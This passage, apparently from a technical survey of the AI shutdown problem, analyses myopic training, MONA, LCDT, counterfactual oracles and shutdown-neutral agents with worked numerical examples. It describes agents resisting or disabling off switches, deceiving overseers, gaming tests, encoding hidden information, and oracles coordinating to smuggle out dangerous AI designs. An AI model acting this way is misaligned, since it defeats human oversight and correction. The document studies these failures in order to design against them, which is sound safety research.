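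### Training that rewards later effects

Setting the discount factor to 0 in the learning rule doesn't guarantee a myopic agent. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
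| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Giving up reward now to disable an off switch before the next step has the same structure. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should always defect, and a simple policy-gradient learner almost always did.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner still had a discount factor of 0. Learners that had treated their later selves well had higher rewards when compared with the others, so the selection step favoured them. This incentive was already present under the original algorithm, but the earlier results had not revealed it.

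Cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every step, so a longer time scale can't explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection responded to a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and therefore gets a higher reward. They found the same effect without selection, in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

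This is evidential reasoning about the agent's own act. Let m be the probability that the previous action was the same as the current one. Conditional on the current action, the expected reward is 0.5 − m for defecting and m − 1 for cooperating, so cooperating looks better when m is above 0.75. Intervening on the current action leaves the previous action fixed, which makes defecting better by 0.5. A learning rule that estimates values by conditioning can therefore produce an agent that behaves as EDT recommends, even if the designer intended it to follow CDT.

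As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited another. This lowered cooperation nearly to its original level in most settings, though small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further. A designer who relies on a short horizon therefore has to check every process that selects among agents, as well as the learning rule itself.

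### Cooperation with other steps

Even an agent that values only the present may act in ways that benefit later steps. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) describes an agent that can gain 1 now, but doing so makes the agent in the next episode lose 10. If the agent expects its predecessor to have reasoned as it does, it may decline the gain, because declining is evidence that its predecessor declined too.

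In a shutdown version, the agent in each episode can give up 1 unit of reward to disable the off switch for the next episode, which gives the next agent 10 units. Suppose each agent expects its predecessor to have made the same choice as it does with probability m. Under EDT, the expected reward is 10m − 1 for disabling the switch and 10(1 − m) for leaving it on, so the agent disables it if m is above 0.55. An FDT agent does the same if both choices come from one decision rule. A CDT agent leaves the switch on because its predecessor has already acted. Limiting an agent's concern to its own episode therefore removes this incentive only if the agent also reasons causally.

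Causal reasoning doesn't help if the agent is unsure which step it is at. Suppose the act that gains 1 also takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, including the one that acts if it is past that step. An agent that puts more than a 10% chance on being past step 1,000 won't take the act, purely for its own present benefit. Similarly, an agent that can't tell training from deployment could hide its intentions during training because it thinks it might already be in deployment.

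Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. An agent following it would defect against its copies, break deals with itself at other time steps, never doubt which time step it is at, and refuse to give anything up to benefit its past self. It would never turn itself into a different kind of agent or build one. They think CDT meets most of these requirements but fails the last, since a CDT agent can gain by replacing its decision theory.

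### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

An agent that ignores the future entirely would be useless for most work. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, gets the foresight from the overseer instead. The agent learns to choose the act a in state s that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the act will help later on. The agent has a reason to disable its off switch only if doing so pays immediately or the overseer approves.

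The experiments in *MONA* compare this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

- *Writing code.* A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which earned high rewards for bad code. The MONA model earned lower rewards but did better on a separate set of good tests.
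- *Judging loans.* A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't.
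- *Pushing boxes.* An agent in a grid world earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box so that it could push in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

The third experiment is the simplest, but it bears most directly on shutdown because the camera is in effect an automatic off switch. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they could still find a horizon at which it didn't block the camera.

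The approval must not depend on what happens after the act. In the loan experiment, the researchers tried basing approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The agent learned to steer the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. In the extreme case, if the overseer waits for the final outcome and rewards each act accordingly, MONA is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

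MONA has other limits. It doesn't prevent misbehaviour that earns reward within a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected answers. It also gives up good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good, like move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and experts first took for a mistake. And it removes a reward for long-term scheming but doesn't ensure that the trained model has no long-term goals.

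Redwood Research suggests using MONA to produce agents that care only about the return on a single action, then setting the approval term to zero in deployment. Each action's return would then equal the reward for the whole episode, so the agent should be as useful as one trained in the ordinary way, while a single action would give it little opportunity to take over. But removing the approval term seems to undo much of the benefit for an off switch. If the reward comes at the end of the episode, pressing the switch before then lowers the return on the current action, so the agent again has a reason to prevent it.

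Even with the approval term, the agent can gain by misleading the person who gives approval. If it persuades her that disabling the switch is harmless, it gets the reward within the same step. Limiting the channels through which consequences count is meant to prevent this kind of influence.

### Ignoring effects through other agents

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, proposed an agent that gives itself no credit for anything it achieves through another agent. LCDT stands for lonely causal decision theory. It requires a causal graph in which labels mark the decisions of all agents, including people and the agent's own later selves. The agent then chooses in three steps:

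1. On every path from its present decision to another decision node, it cuts the last link, the one that enters that node.
2. It gives each node it has cut off a fixed probability distribution, by averaging over a prior for its own present act.
3. It picks the act with the best expected effects in the altered graph, as a CDT agent would.

The cuts apply only while the agent is deciding, so it can still learn how people react to it.

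In the earlier example, a lie lowers the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 and the value of continuing from 10 to 9. If shutdown is worth nothing, a CDT agent lies. An LCDT agent whose prior gives the two acts equal weight puts the chance of a press at 0.3 whichever act it chooses. Honesty is then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and lying 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, so the agent has no reason to lie.

Shimi and Hubinger tested the theory on problems they chose to show both deception and usefulness. Several involve HCH, an idealised adviser consisting of a human who can consult copies of HCH.

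| Problem | CDT | LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate a person or HCH | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Imitate a person repeatedly, where failing every early round guarantees a match in the last, more valuable one | Fails early rounds on purpose | Imitates in every round |
| Defect now for a small gain if this is training, or a large one if it is deployment | Sometimes waits for deployment | Defects at once |
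| Win approval from a program that checks the answer | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Win approval from a person who reads the answer | Succeeds | Is indifferent between answers |
| Imitate HCH, with a chance to alter its own model of HCH | Makes the model easier to predict | Sees no point in altering it |

The aim is an agent that never waits for a better moment to defect, so that if it behaves well in training, it will also behave well afterwards. An agent that defects at once counts as a success because developers can see the defection during training.

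An LCDT agent has no reason to ask someone to open a door, because it assumes its actions can't affect other people's decisions. Holtman pointed out in a comment that if a person supplies the agent's reward, the agent rates every policy equally. The agent also has no incentive to warn its overseer about a fault, though Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to do so. Shimi and Hubinger accept these limits and propose using LCDT agents mainly to simulate HCH or other systems. Holtman saw a wider use in tasks where a sensor supplies the reward and the people nearby are only bystanders, whom the agent would have less reason to manipulate.

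### Cutting the wire

An off switch works through a person and a wire, and an LCDT agent ignores only its influence on the person. Cutting the wire keeps the agent on without changing anyone else's decision, so the agent counts that effect in full. Suppose it has started a job that will finish by itself unless the power goes off. The job is worth 10 to the agent, the prior chance that the person presses the switch is 0.3, and cutting the wire reduces the agent's payoff by 1.

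- Leaving the wire alone is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.
- Cutting it is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

The agent gains 2 by cutting the wire, and would cut it as long as the act of cutting subtracted less than 3 from its payoff. It also has no reason to cut the wire secretly, since it doesn't expect the overseer to react.

A commenter on the proposal described a similar case in which an agent can't change which of two buttons someone presses but can swap what the buttons do. The commenter thought the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, so developers could often find and correct it in training. But repeated correction would leave the swaps that nobody had noticed, the commenter argued. One of the proposal's authors agreed that the agent would reveal the swap, but added that LCDT isn't meant to settle what developers should do once they find one. A developer can test an off switch for a cut wire fairly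 easily, but testing for every physical way a press might fail is much harder.

The result also depends on how the analyst draws the graph. If the job needs the agent's own later decisions, and shutdown matters only because it prevents them, every path from the wire to utility runs through a decision node. The agent cuts those paths too, so it is indifferent to being off. One critic noted that such an agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes its later self will act the same way regardless.

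If shutdown instead directly affects the result of those later decisions, the agent's incentives depend on its prior over what it will do later. An agent that expects to do nothing from the next moment on has little reason to stay running, but it also won't begin any task that takes several steps. An agent that expects to carry on working has a reason to disable the off-switch.

A designer could label the shutdown itself as another agent's decision. The agent would then put the chance of shutdown at 0.3 whether or not it cut the wire, and would leave the wire alone because cutting it would lower its utility by 1. With this label, LCDT resembles causal indifference with weights taken from the prior, so the agent would probably accept similar bad bets about whether the switch works.

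### Labels, kites and self-modification

LCDT's guarantees depend on those labels. If the agent's model represents the overseer as a collection of nerve cells, none of them labelled as an agent, LCDT doesn't stop it from deceiving her. An unlabelled automatic monitor that presses the switch raises the same problem. Shimi and Hubinger hope that learned models will contain the concept of an agent anyway, and suggest training the system to apply it as people do, since people tend to see agents where there are none. But every extra label also removes something the agent can usefully influence.

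Even with correct labels, the altered graph can contradict itself. The critic who raised the disk-space case imagined an agent that burns someone's kite and may be 99% sure that the kite is gone but 80% sure that its owner is still flying it. Hubinger accepted this because the contradiction exists only at the moment of decision and doesn't affect what the agent learns. The critic was more worried that the agent would accept any amount of harm done through other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere. This worry seems right, and it makes LCDT a poor choice for an agent that acts freely in the world. Hubinger proposed giving the agent only the goal of imitating HCH, which wouldn't do such things, but this moves much of the safety problem to HCH.

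Critics also doubted that a capable agent would keep a decision theory that misrepresents its own influence, since it could work out that the missing links exist. Hubinger replied that the agent may know this, but it would have to use LCDT to decide whether to abandon LCDT, and under LCDT changing its later decisions achieves nothing. An agent using a weaker version of the theory, which counts effects that pass through one other decision before making the cut, does modify itself in most of the test problems that allow it.

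The reply shows that an LCDT agent has no reason either to change its decision theory or to preserve it. It will accept a change to its code that brings some other gain, such as freed disk space. Similarly, it has no reason to build a subagent to resist shutdown on its behalf, but if it starts one for some other reason, it has no incentive to make sure the subagent obeys the button.

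## Oracles rewarded only when their answer goes unread

An *oracle* is a system that can act on the world only by answering questions. The designer of a *counterfactual oracle* gives it no reward for any answer that people read, so it doesn't need a model that labels people as agents, whereas an LCDT agent ignores its influence on people only if its model labels them that way.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

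An oracle's answers can still affect the world. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a respected question-answering system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the system receives a perfect score for accuracy.

Designers usually score forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster expects its best score if it reports what it believes. One such rule is squared error, which penalizes a forecast of p by (outcome − p)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The guarantee that honest reporting has the best expected score assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this condition in 1956.

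Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Customers read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability of p, the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

In this example, three forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) are *fixed points*, meaning they are accurate once published. Suppose also that the chance of a run is 20% if nobody sees a forecast.

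| Forecast | Chance of a run if customers read it | Expected penalty if they read it | Expected penalty if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 15.8% | 0.135 | **0.16** |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 94.6% | **0.054** | 0.80 |

An ordinary predictor that accounts for its own influence announces that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly inaccurate, but it makes the outcome so predictable that the predictor's penalty is lower than at any fixed point. *Underspecification of oracle AI* warns that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even when they don't end in a fixed point.

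A system trained only on past data gets no direct reward for this behaviour. But according to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), it could still arise if a model has learned to search for the prediction with the best expected score, or through population-based training or economic competition between predictors.

### The reward and the cut path

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that release would give it the highest possible reward. Their design relies on a low-probability random event, the *erasure*.

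- If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and the overseer switches it off. Only then does anyone read the answer.
- If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer against it and ends the episode.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. Since an erased answer can't affect F, the oracle does best to answer

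o = E[F | erasure]

In the bank example, with a 1% chance of erasure, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 for forecasting 100% and 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0016 for forecasting 20%. The oracle therefore forecasts 20%.

Everitt and colleagues show why with causal influence diagrams. In simplified form, the paths from the answer through its readers are:

```
Ordinary oracle    answer → readers → outcome → reward
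Answer read        answer → readers → outcome  ✕  reward (always 0)
Answer erased      answer  ✕  readers → outcome → reward
```

In the first and third cases, an arrow also runs directly from the answer to the reward, because the score compares the answer with the outcome. Whenever the answer can affect the outcome, the outcome doesn't affect the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the actual world and the world without a reader side by side, and only the second affects the reward.

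The same cut removes the incentive to argue against shutdown. Suppose an accurate answer scores 1, while a manipulative answer scores 0.2 but would persuade a reader to keep the oracle running. Staying on would bring an ordinary oracle another 10, so it manipulates. The counterfactual oracle, through effective disbelief, acts as if nobody will read its answer. With a 1% chance of erasure, it expects 0.01 from accuracy and 0.002 from manipulation, because by the time anyone reads the answer, the oracle is off and its reward is settled.

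The oracle would still gain by preventing a press of the off switch during an erased episode if the press would cancel a positive score. It can't prevent the press through an answer that nobody reads, but it could if it had another way to act. The design therefore depends on the answer being the oracle's only output.

### Influence over the erasure

The oracle must also be unable to influence whether an erasure happens. Otherwise, its incentive depends on the sign of its expected score. With the squared penalty, the bank oracle expects −0.16 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, so it gains by making erasures rarer. Adding 1 to every score given after an erasure reverses this incentive, because the oracle then expects 0.84 after an erasure and still gets 0 otherwise. Raising the chance of an erasure from 1% to 50% would increase its expected reward from 0.0084 to 0.42.

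A sensible precaution is to draw the random number before the oracle sees the question, using a source it can't predict or affect. The erasure must also be complete. If staff can recover erased answers from a log, those answers can influence the outcome, and the oracle can again gain reward from self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the automatic scoring system must itself resist manipulation, since it processes the erased answers, which are the only ones that earn reward.

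### Answers about a world without answers

The oracle's forecast of a 20% chance of a run is correct if nobody reads it, but the chance falls to 15.8% once customers do. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that such an answer describes the wrong world, because people who ask a question intend to read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the effect by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the oracle published a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. If the oracle published correct counterfactual predictions for all the companies, every profit would rise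 by 30%, so investors could still use the predictions to rank the companies.

The error can be much worse when the question concerns shutdown. Suppose an overseer asks the oracle how likely another AI system is to cause an accident this week. Without a forecast, she shuts that system down nine times out of ten as a precaution. If it runs, the chance of an accident is 50%. The oracle correctly answers 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. The overseer reads this, leaves the system on, and faces a 50% risk.

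She should have asked what would happen if she left the system running. To score that answer, she has to leave the system running in some of the cases where the oracle's answer is erased, and choose those cases at random. If she chose only cases that looked safe, the oracle would learn the risk conditional on her seeing no warning signs, not the risk under an intervention. Armstrong and O'Rourke make a similar point about medicine: an oracle can usefully predict whether a treatment will work only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure.

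### The cost of erased cases

A counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that are erased before anyone reads them. With a 1% chance of erasure, it takes about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. Raising the chance to 50% reduces this to 2,000 questions but erases half the answers. The overseer can't recover an erased answer by asking again, for reasons that involve other oracles. To score an erased answer, she may also have to wait years for the outcome, or let an accident happen that the forecast could have prevented.

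*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that erases answers only in the agent's planning model, so people can read every real answer. This avoids wasting answers but relies on the model correctly predicting what would happen without one.

### Several oracles

Suppose an erasure hides the first oracle's answer and the overseer asks a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects this, it will predict what happens after people read the second oracle's answer. That answer may be manipulative or self-fulfilling, so Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out asking again. The same problem arises if two companies run separate oracles and one company publishes its oracle's forecast while the other oracle's forecast is hidden.

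Oracles may also help each other deliberately. In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong argues that this can happen with only two counterfactual oracles. Each puts the design of a dangerous AI into its answer, perhaps in the least significant digits, and that AI would give the other oracle the maximum reward. An oracle therefore gains when its own answer is erased and people read the other's, though it gains nothing when people read its own.

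For example, suppose each oracle has an independent 1% chance of erasure and an honest answer scores 0.80 on average. Including the design lowers an oracle's own score by 0.01. If people build the AI that the other oracle described, that AI raises the first oracle's score by 0.20. When one answer is erased, people read the other 99% of the time, so the other oracle's design adds 0.198 on average.

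| | Other oracle is honest | Other oracle includes a design |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| Include a design | 0.79 | 0.988 |

A CDT oracle answers honestly because including a design lowers its score by 0.01 whatever the other oracle does. An EDT oracle includes a design if it thinks the other oracle is more than about 53% likely to make the same choice. An FDT oracle includes one if both oracles follow the same decision rule, since each then scores 0.988 by including a design and 0.80 by answering honestly.

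A single oracle that answers a series of questions can cooperate with itself in the same way. If people read this week's answer, it can help next week's answer score well if that one is erased. Limiting each episode's reward to that episode doesn't prevent this under EDT or FDT, for the same reason that it didn't for myopic agents. One oracle's published answer could also help another oracle by persuading the overseer to leave it running until it collects its score.

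Using CDT in one's own oracle may not be enough, because other developers may use other decision theories. Suppose an FDT oracle is certain to include in its answer a design for an AI. That AI would reward the CDT oracle only if the CDT oracle's answer also included such a design. The CDT oracle then gets a higher score by including one, and it needs only causal reasoning to see this.

A commenter on Armstrong's post describes a case without bargaining. One oracle predicts stock prices and another predicts crop yields, and each simulates the other. Both could output numbers that encode the same dangerous program, which would then manipulate prices and harvests to match. Each oracle's prediction would be correct even if its own answer went unread, because the other's answer would be enough to start the program.

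### Breaking the coordination

The simplest fix is to use one random draw for all the oracles, so that erasure hides every answer and no published answer can help an erased one. Armstrong and O'Rourke already allow several questions to share one erasure. But a developer can't make its competitors use the same draw, and for a series of questions, the erasure would have to cover every answer due to be published before the erased one is scored.

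Another repair changes how the oracle reasons. The oracle first works out, as an FDT agent would, what the world would be like if its decision rule produced a harmless default answer. It then holds that world fixed and chooses its actual answer as a CDT agent would. A second oracle that predicts this has no reason to offer help, since it would get none in return. The repair can still fail if the second oracle offers help unconditionally. The first oracle also has reason to build a successor that reasons differently, so the designer has to prevent self-modification.

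Armstrong had an earlier method for blocking *acausal trade*, which is cooperation between agents that can't affect each other, but he doubted it would work here. The dangerous AI could probably see what each oracle had done, so it could reward the oracles by ordinary causal means.

The commenter with the stock and crop example proposed that each oracle suppose its algorithm outputs "null" wherever it runs, including inside other oracles' simulations. The other oracle would then be effectively alone, and by induction any number of oracles would be safe. Another participant pointed out that the second oracle might not know about the null output. The commenter replied that the first oracle could search its simulation for every computation with the same logical structure as its own and delete their outputs. That search needs a test for whether two systems run the same algorithm, and MacAskill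 doubts anyone can supply one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers instead of hiding its answers. It has a coordination problem too. If messages of up to 5 bits are safe, two oracles could together give a 10-bit answer, but they could also each send half of a dangerous message. The overseer can prevent this by scoring the first oracle and ending its episode before starting the second. If she can't check the first half alone, she shouldn't split the question.

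### Predictions that people are meant to read

Later work tries to make published predictions trustworthy. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the best-scoring report isn't a fixed point, even when exactly one exists. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast's influence is bounded, a designer can choose a rule that brings the best report as close to a fixed point as desired, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes. In their simulations with a quadratic rule, errors above 5–10% were common. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

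In joint scoring, the reader instead asks for a forecast for each action she might take. A forecast affects the outcome only through the action she chooses in response, so conditioning on that action removes the influence. A predictor could still lie about one action to steer her towards another that is easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* therefore puts predictors in zero-sum competition, so that none of them gains an advantage by making the world easier for everyone to predict.

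Accuracy alone doesn't determine which fixed point the oracle reports. In the bank example, 10% and 90% are both accurate once published, and they have the same expected penalty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose which prediction comes true.

Heitzig removes this choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. The simplest set is an interval. One end is the probability if no forecast is published, and the other is the fixed point that people would reach by repeatedly publishing a forecast and updating it. For the bank, repeated updating moves the forecast from 20% to 15.8% and eventually to 10%, so the oracle reports "10% to 20%". The result holds if higher forecasts never lower the chance of the event, and if people's reaction to a range always falls within the range of their reactions to the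 individual forecasts in it. The interval leaves out 90%, even though customers would make that forecast true if they heard it. Heitzig also defines a wider set that includes every fixed point, but it may be too wide to be useful. Both versions require the oracle to estimate how people would react to announcements that nobody has made.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues instead train a predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the consequences of its answers, so they don't need cases where the answer is erased. The predictor treats a published answer as an intervention, and separate code chooses between fixed points using written criteria that people can audit. Heitzig offers his rule as one such criterion.

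Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × r. Here r is the share of predictors that are dangerous before training, taken at the level of training loss where that share is largest, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply it. If r is one in a million and C is 1,000, the bound is 0.1%. They argue that both numbers should be small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training doesn't reward such errors, but they have not measured either number. The bound applies to a single predictor, and they leave open whether several would remain safe together.

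## Agents with no preference between shorter and longer operation

A counterfactual oracle avoids most off-switch incentives because it does little except answer questions. The remedies for agents that act in the world change what the agent values or which consequences it counts, but nearly all of them leave it able to rank any two outcomes. After proving his theorems, Thornley developed a design that removes part of that ranking, so the agent has no preference about how long it operates.

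### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent that is *indifferent* between two options will prefer either one after even a slight improvement to it. An agent with a *preferential gap* between them may still have no preference after the improvement. Researchers can distinguish the two by slightly improving one option and checking whether the agent now always chooses it.

Thornley gives the example of someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. This person may also choose at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, although they would always take mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign pistachio the same utility as both kinds of mint while assigning mint with chips a higher utility than plain mint.

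*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* shows why a complete ranking can't produce the behaviour that designers want. Let A1 and A2 be outcomes in which the shutdown button isn't pressed, with A2 better for the task, and let B be an outcome in which it is pressed. The agent should give up resources to get A2 instead of A1, but never to swap A1 or A2 for B, or B for either of them. If it could rank all three, it would have to value A1 and A2 equally with B, and therefore equally with each other, so it would do no work to get A2. Compensation avoids this only by changing the value of B whenever the agent's prospects change.

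### Preferences within each length

A *trajectory* is one possible history of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. If its job is to make money, it prefers earning $5 in two steps to earning $4 in two steps, but has no preference between earning $4 in two steps and $1,000 in three. Changing the amounts would not create a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

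In this scheme, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Thornley argues that this does not make a POST agent resist shutdown at random, because competent agents in the real world choose between *lotteries*, or probability distributions over trajectories, and these always cover the same lengths. The chance of an early shutdown might be 1% if the agent resists and 99% if it doesn't, but every length is possible either way, so the agent can have a firm preference between resisting and allowing shutdown. The table shows the conditions that lead from POST to an agent that allows shutdown.

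| Condition | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Negative dominance | If the agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers some possible trajectory of the one to some possible trajectory of the other | No preference between lotteries that have no lengths in common |
| Acyclicity | The agent's preferences never form a circle | With non-arbitrariness, no preference between lotteries that share only some lengths |
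| Non-arbitrariness | If the agent has any preference between lotteries that share only some lengths, it has one whenever an option is almost certain to turn out better and never turns out worse | As above |
| No costly shifts | If the agent has no preference between several outcomes, it won't pay to change their odds | *Neutrality*: the agent never pays to shift probability between lengths |
| Maximality | The agent never chooses an option if it prefers another one on offer, and chooses at random among the rest | Neutrality also governs choices between more than two options |
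| Costly resistance | For each way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good at every length and better at one | The agent never resists |

Training has to produce POST, but Thornley expects competent agents to meet most of the other conditions without it. For example, a customer with no favourite flavour wouldn't bribe an ice-cream seller to rig the wheel that picks the flavour. Costly resistance depends on the agent's situation, and it usually holds because time and energy spent resisting can't be spent on the task.

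### An example with two lengths

Suppose an agent wants only paperclips, and shutdown comes after either one step or two. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in the first step and has a 10% chance of reaching the second. Resisting leaves no time to make that paperclip but raises the chance of reaching the second step to 90%. If the agent reaches the second step, it makes 2 paperclips there whether or not it resisted.

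| | Total if shutdown follows step 1 | Total if shutdown follows step 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of operation. It allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip at either length, and would still allow it if the second step yielded a million paperclips.

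Neutrality doesn't determine what an agent chooses when each option is better at a different length, such as taking $1 now or investing to get $3 in the next step. With some further conditions, Thornley derives *Neutrality+*, under which the agent adds up its expected utility given each length and ignores how likely each length is. Taking the $1 yields 1 at either length, for a total of 2, while investing yields 0 at the shorter length and 3 at the longer, for a total of 3, so the agent invests. Designers can give the lengths unequal weights, so the agent can plan as if early shutdown were rare or common. Like a causally indifferent agent, it behaves as if it couldn't affect when shutdown happens, even if it knows that it can.

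### Rewarding varied lengths

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* doubts that a single reward number can train an agent to have a preferential gap. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, approached this by making the reward depend on earlier choices that the agent can't remember. Their method is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent repeats the same task many times, and in round i its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

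λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as now, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at the chosen length. Suppose λ is 0.8, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth, the multiplier is 0.64 for the long length and about 1.56 for the short one. Because the agent can't remember its choices, it can't alternate between lengths, so it does best to choose one at random and then collect as much as it can.

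Simple agents learned to do this in a *gridworld*, a small maze of squares. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural-network agents with the standard algorithms PPO and A2C, and tested them in gridworlds they hadn't seen, as described in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Each gridworld contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. A later version of the paper adds two language models trained on 2,048 written prompts. In one prompt, the model has to write a policy memo. It can keep the default shutdown time or request a later one, and in either case it can deliver a better or worse memo. The test used 500 prompts about other kinds of task.

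In the table, evenness is 1 if the agent splits its choices equally between two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Performance is the agent's result as a share of the best possible result for the length it chose. The baseline is ordinary training for the gridworld agents and the original model for the language models.

| Agent | Evenness without DReST | Evenness with DReST | Performance without DReST | Performance with DReST |
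|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Gridworld, A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The ordinary gridworld agents did better than the DReST agents in the training mazes but worse in new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice stopped the DReST agents from overfitting.

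These scores show that the agents vary how long they operate, but an off switch also requires agents that won't accept lower scores to change the odds of an early shutdown. The later version therefore tested the language models on choices they hadn't trained for. In one prompt, a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend time changing the odds to 30% and 70%, which lowers each score by 1. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would refuse.

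After DReST training, Qwen's average probability of giving something up to influence shutdown was 0.30, compared with 0.62 before, and Llama's was 0.23, compared with 0.42. The share of prompts on which this was the more likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. In an earlier experiment, where a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer, the rate fell from 91% to 47%.

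This is a large change from a small amount of training, but neutrality requires that the model never accept a lower score to influence shutdown. Qwen would still do so about three times in ten if its answers were sampled in the usual way. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so left its score unchanged or raised it at every length, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid such options whatever their effect. The prompts also stated every probability, whereas a deployed agent would have to notice for itself that an act affects its shutdown.

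### Exploitation and managing the news

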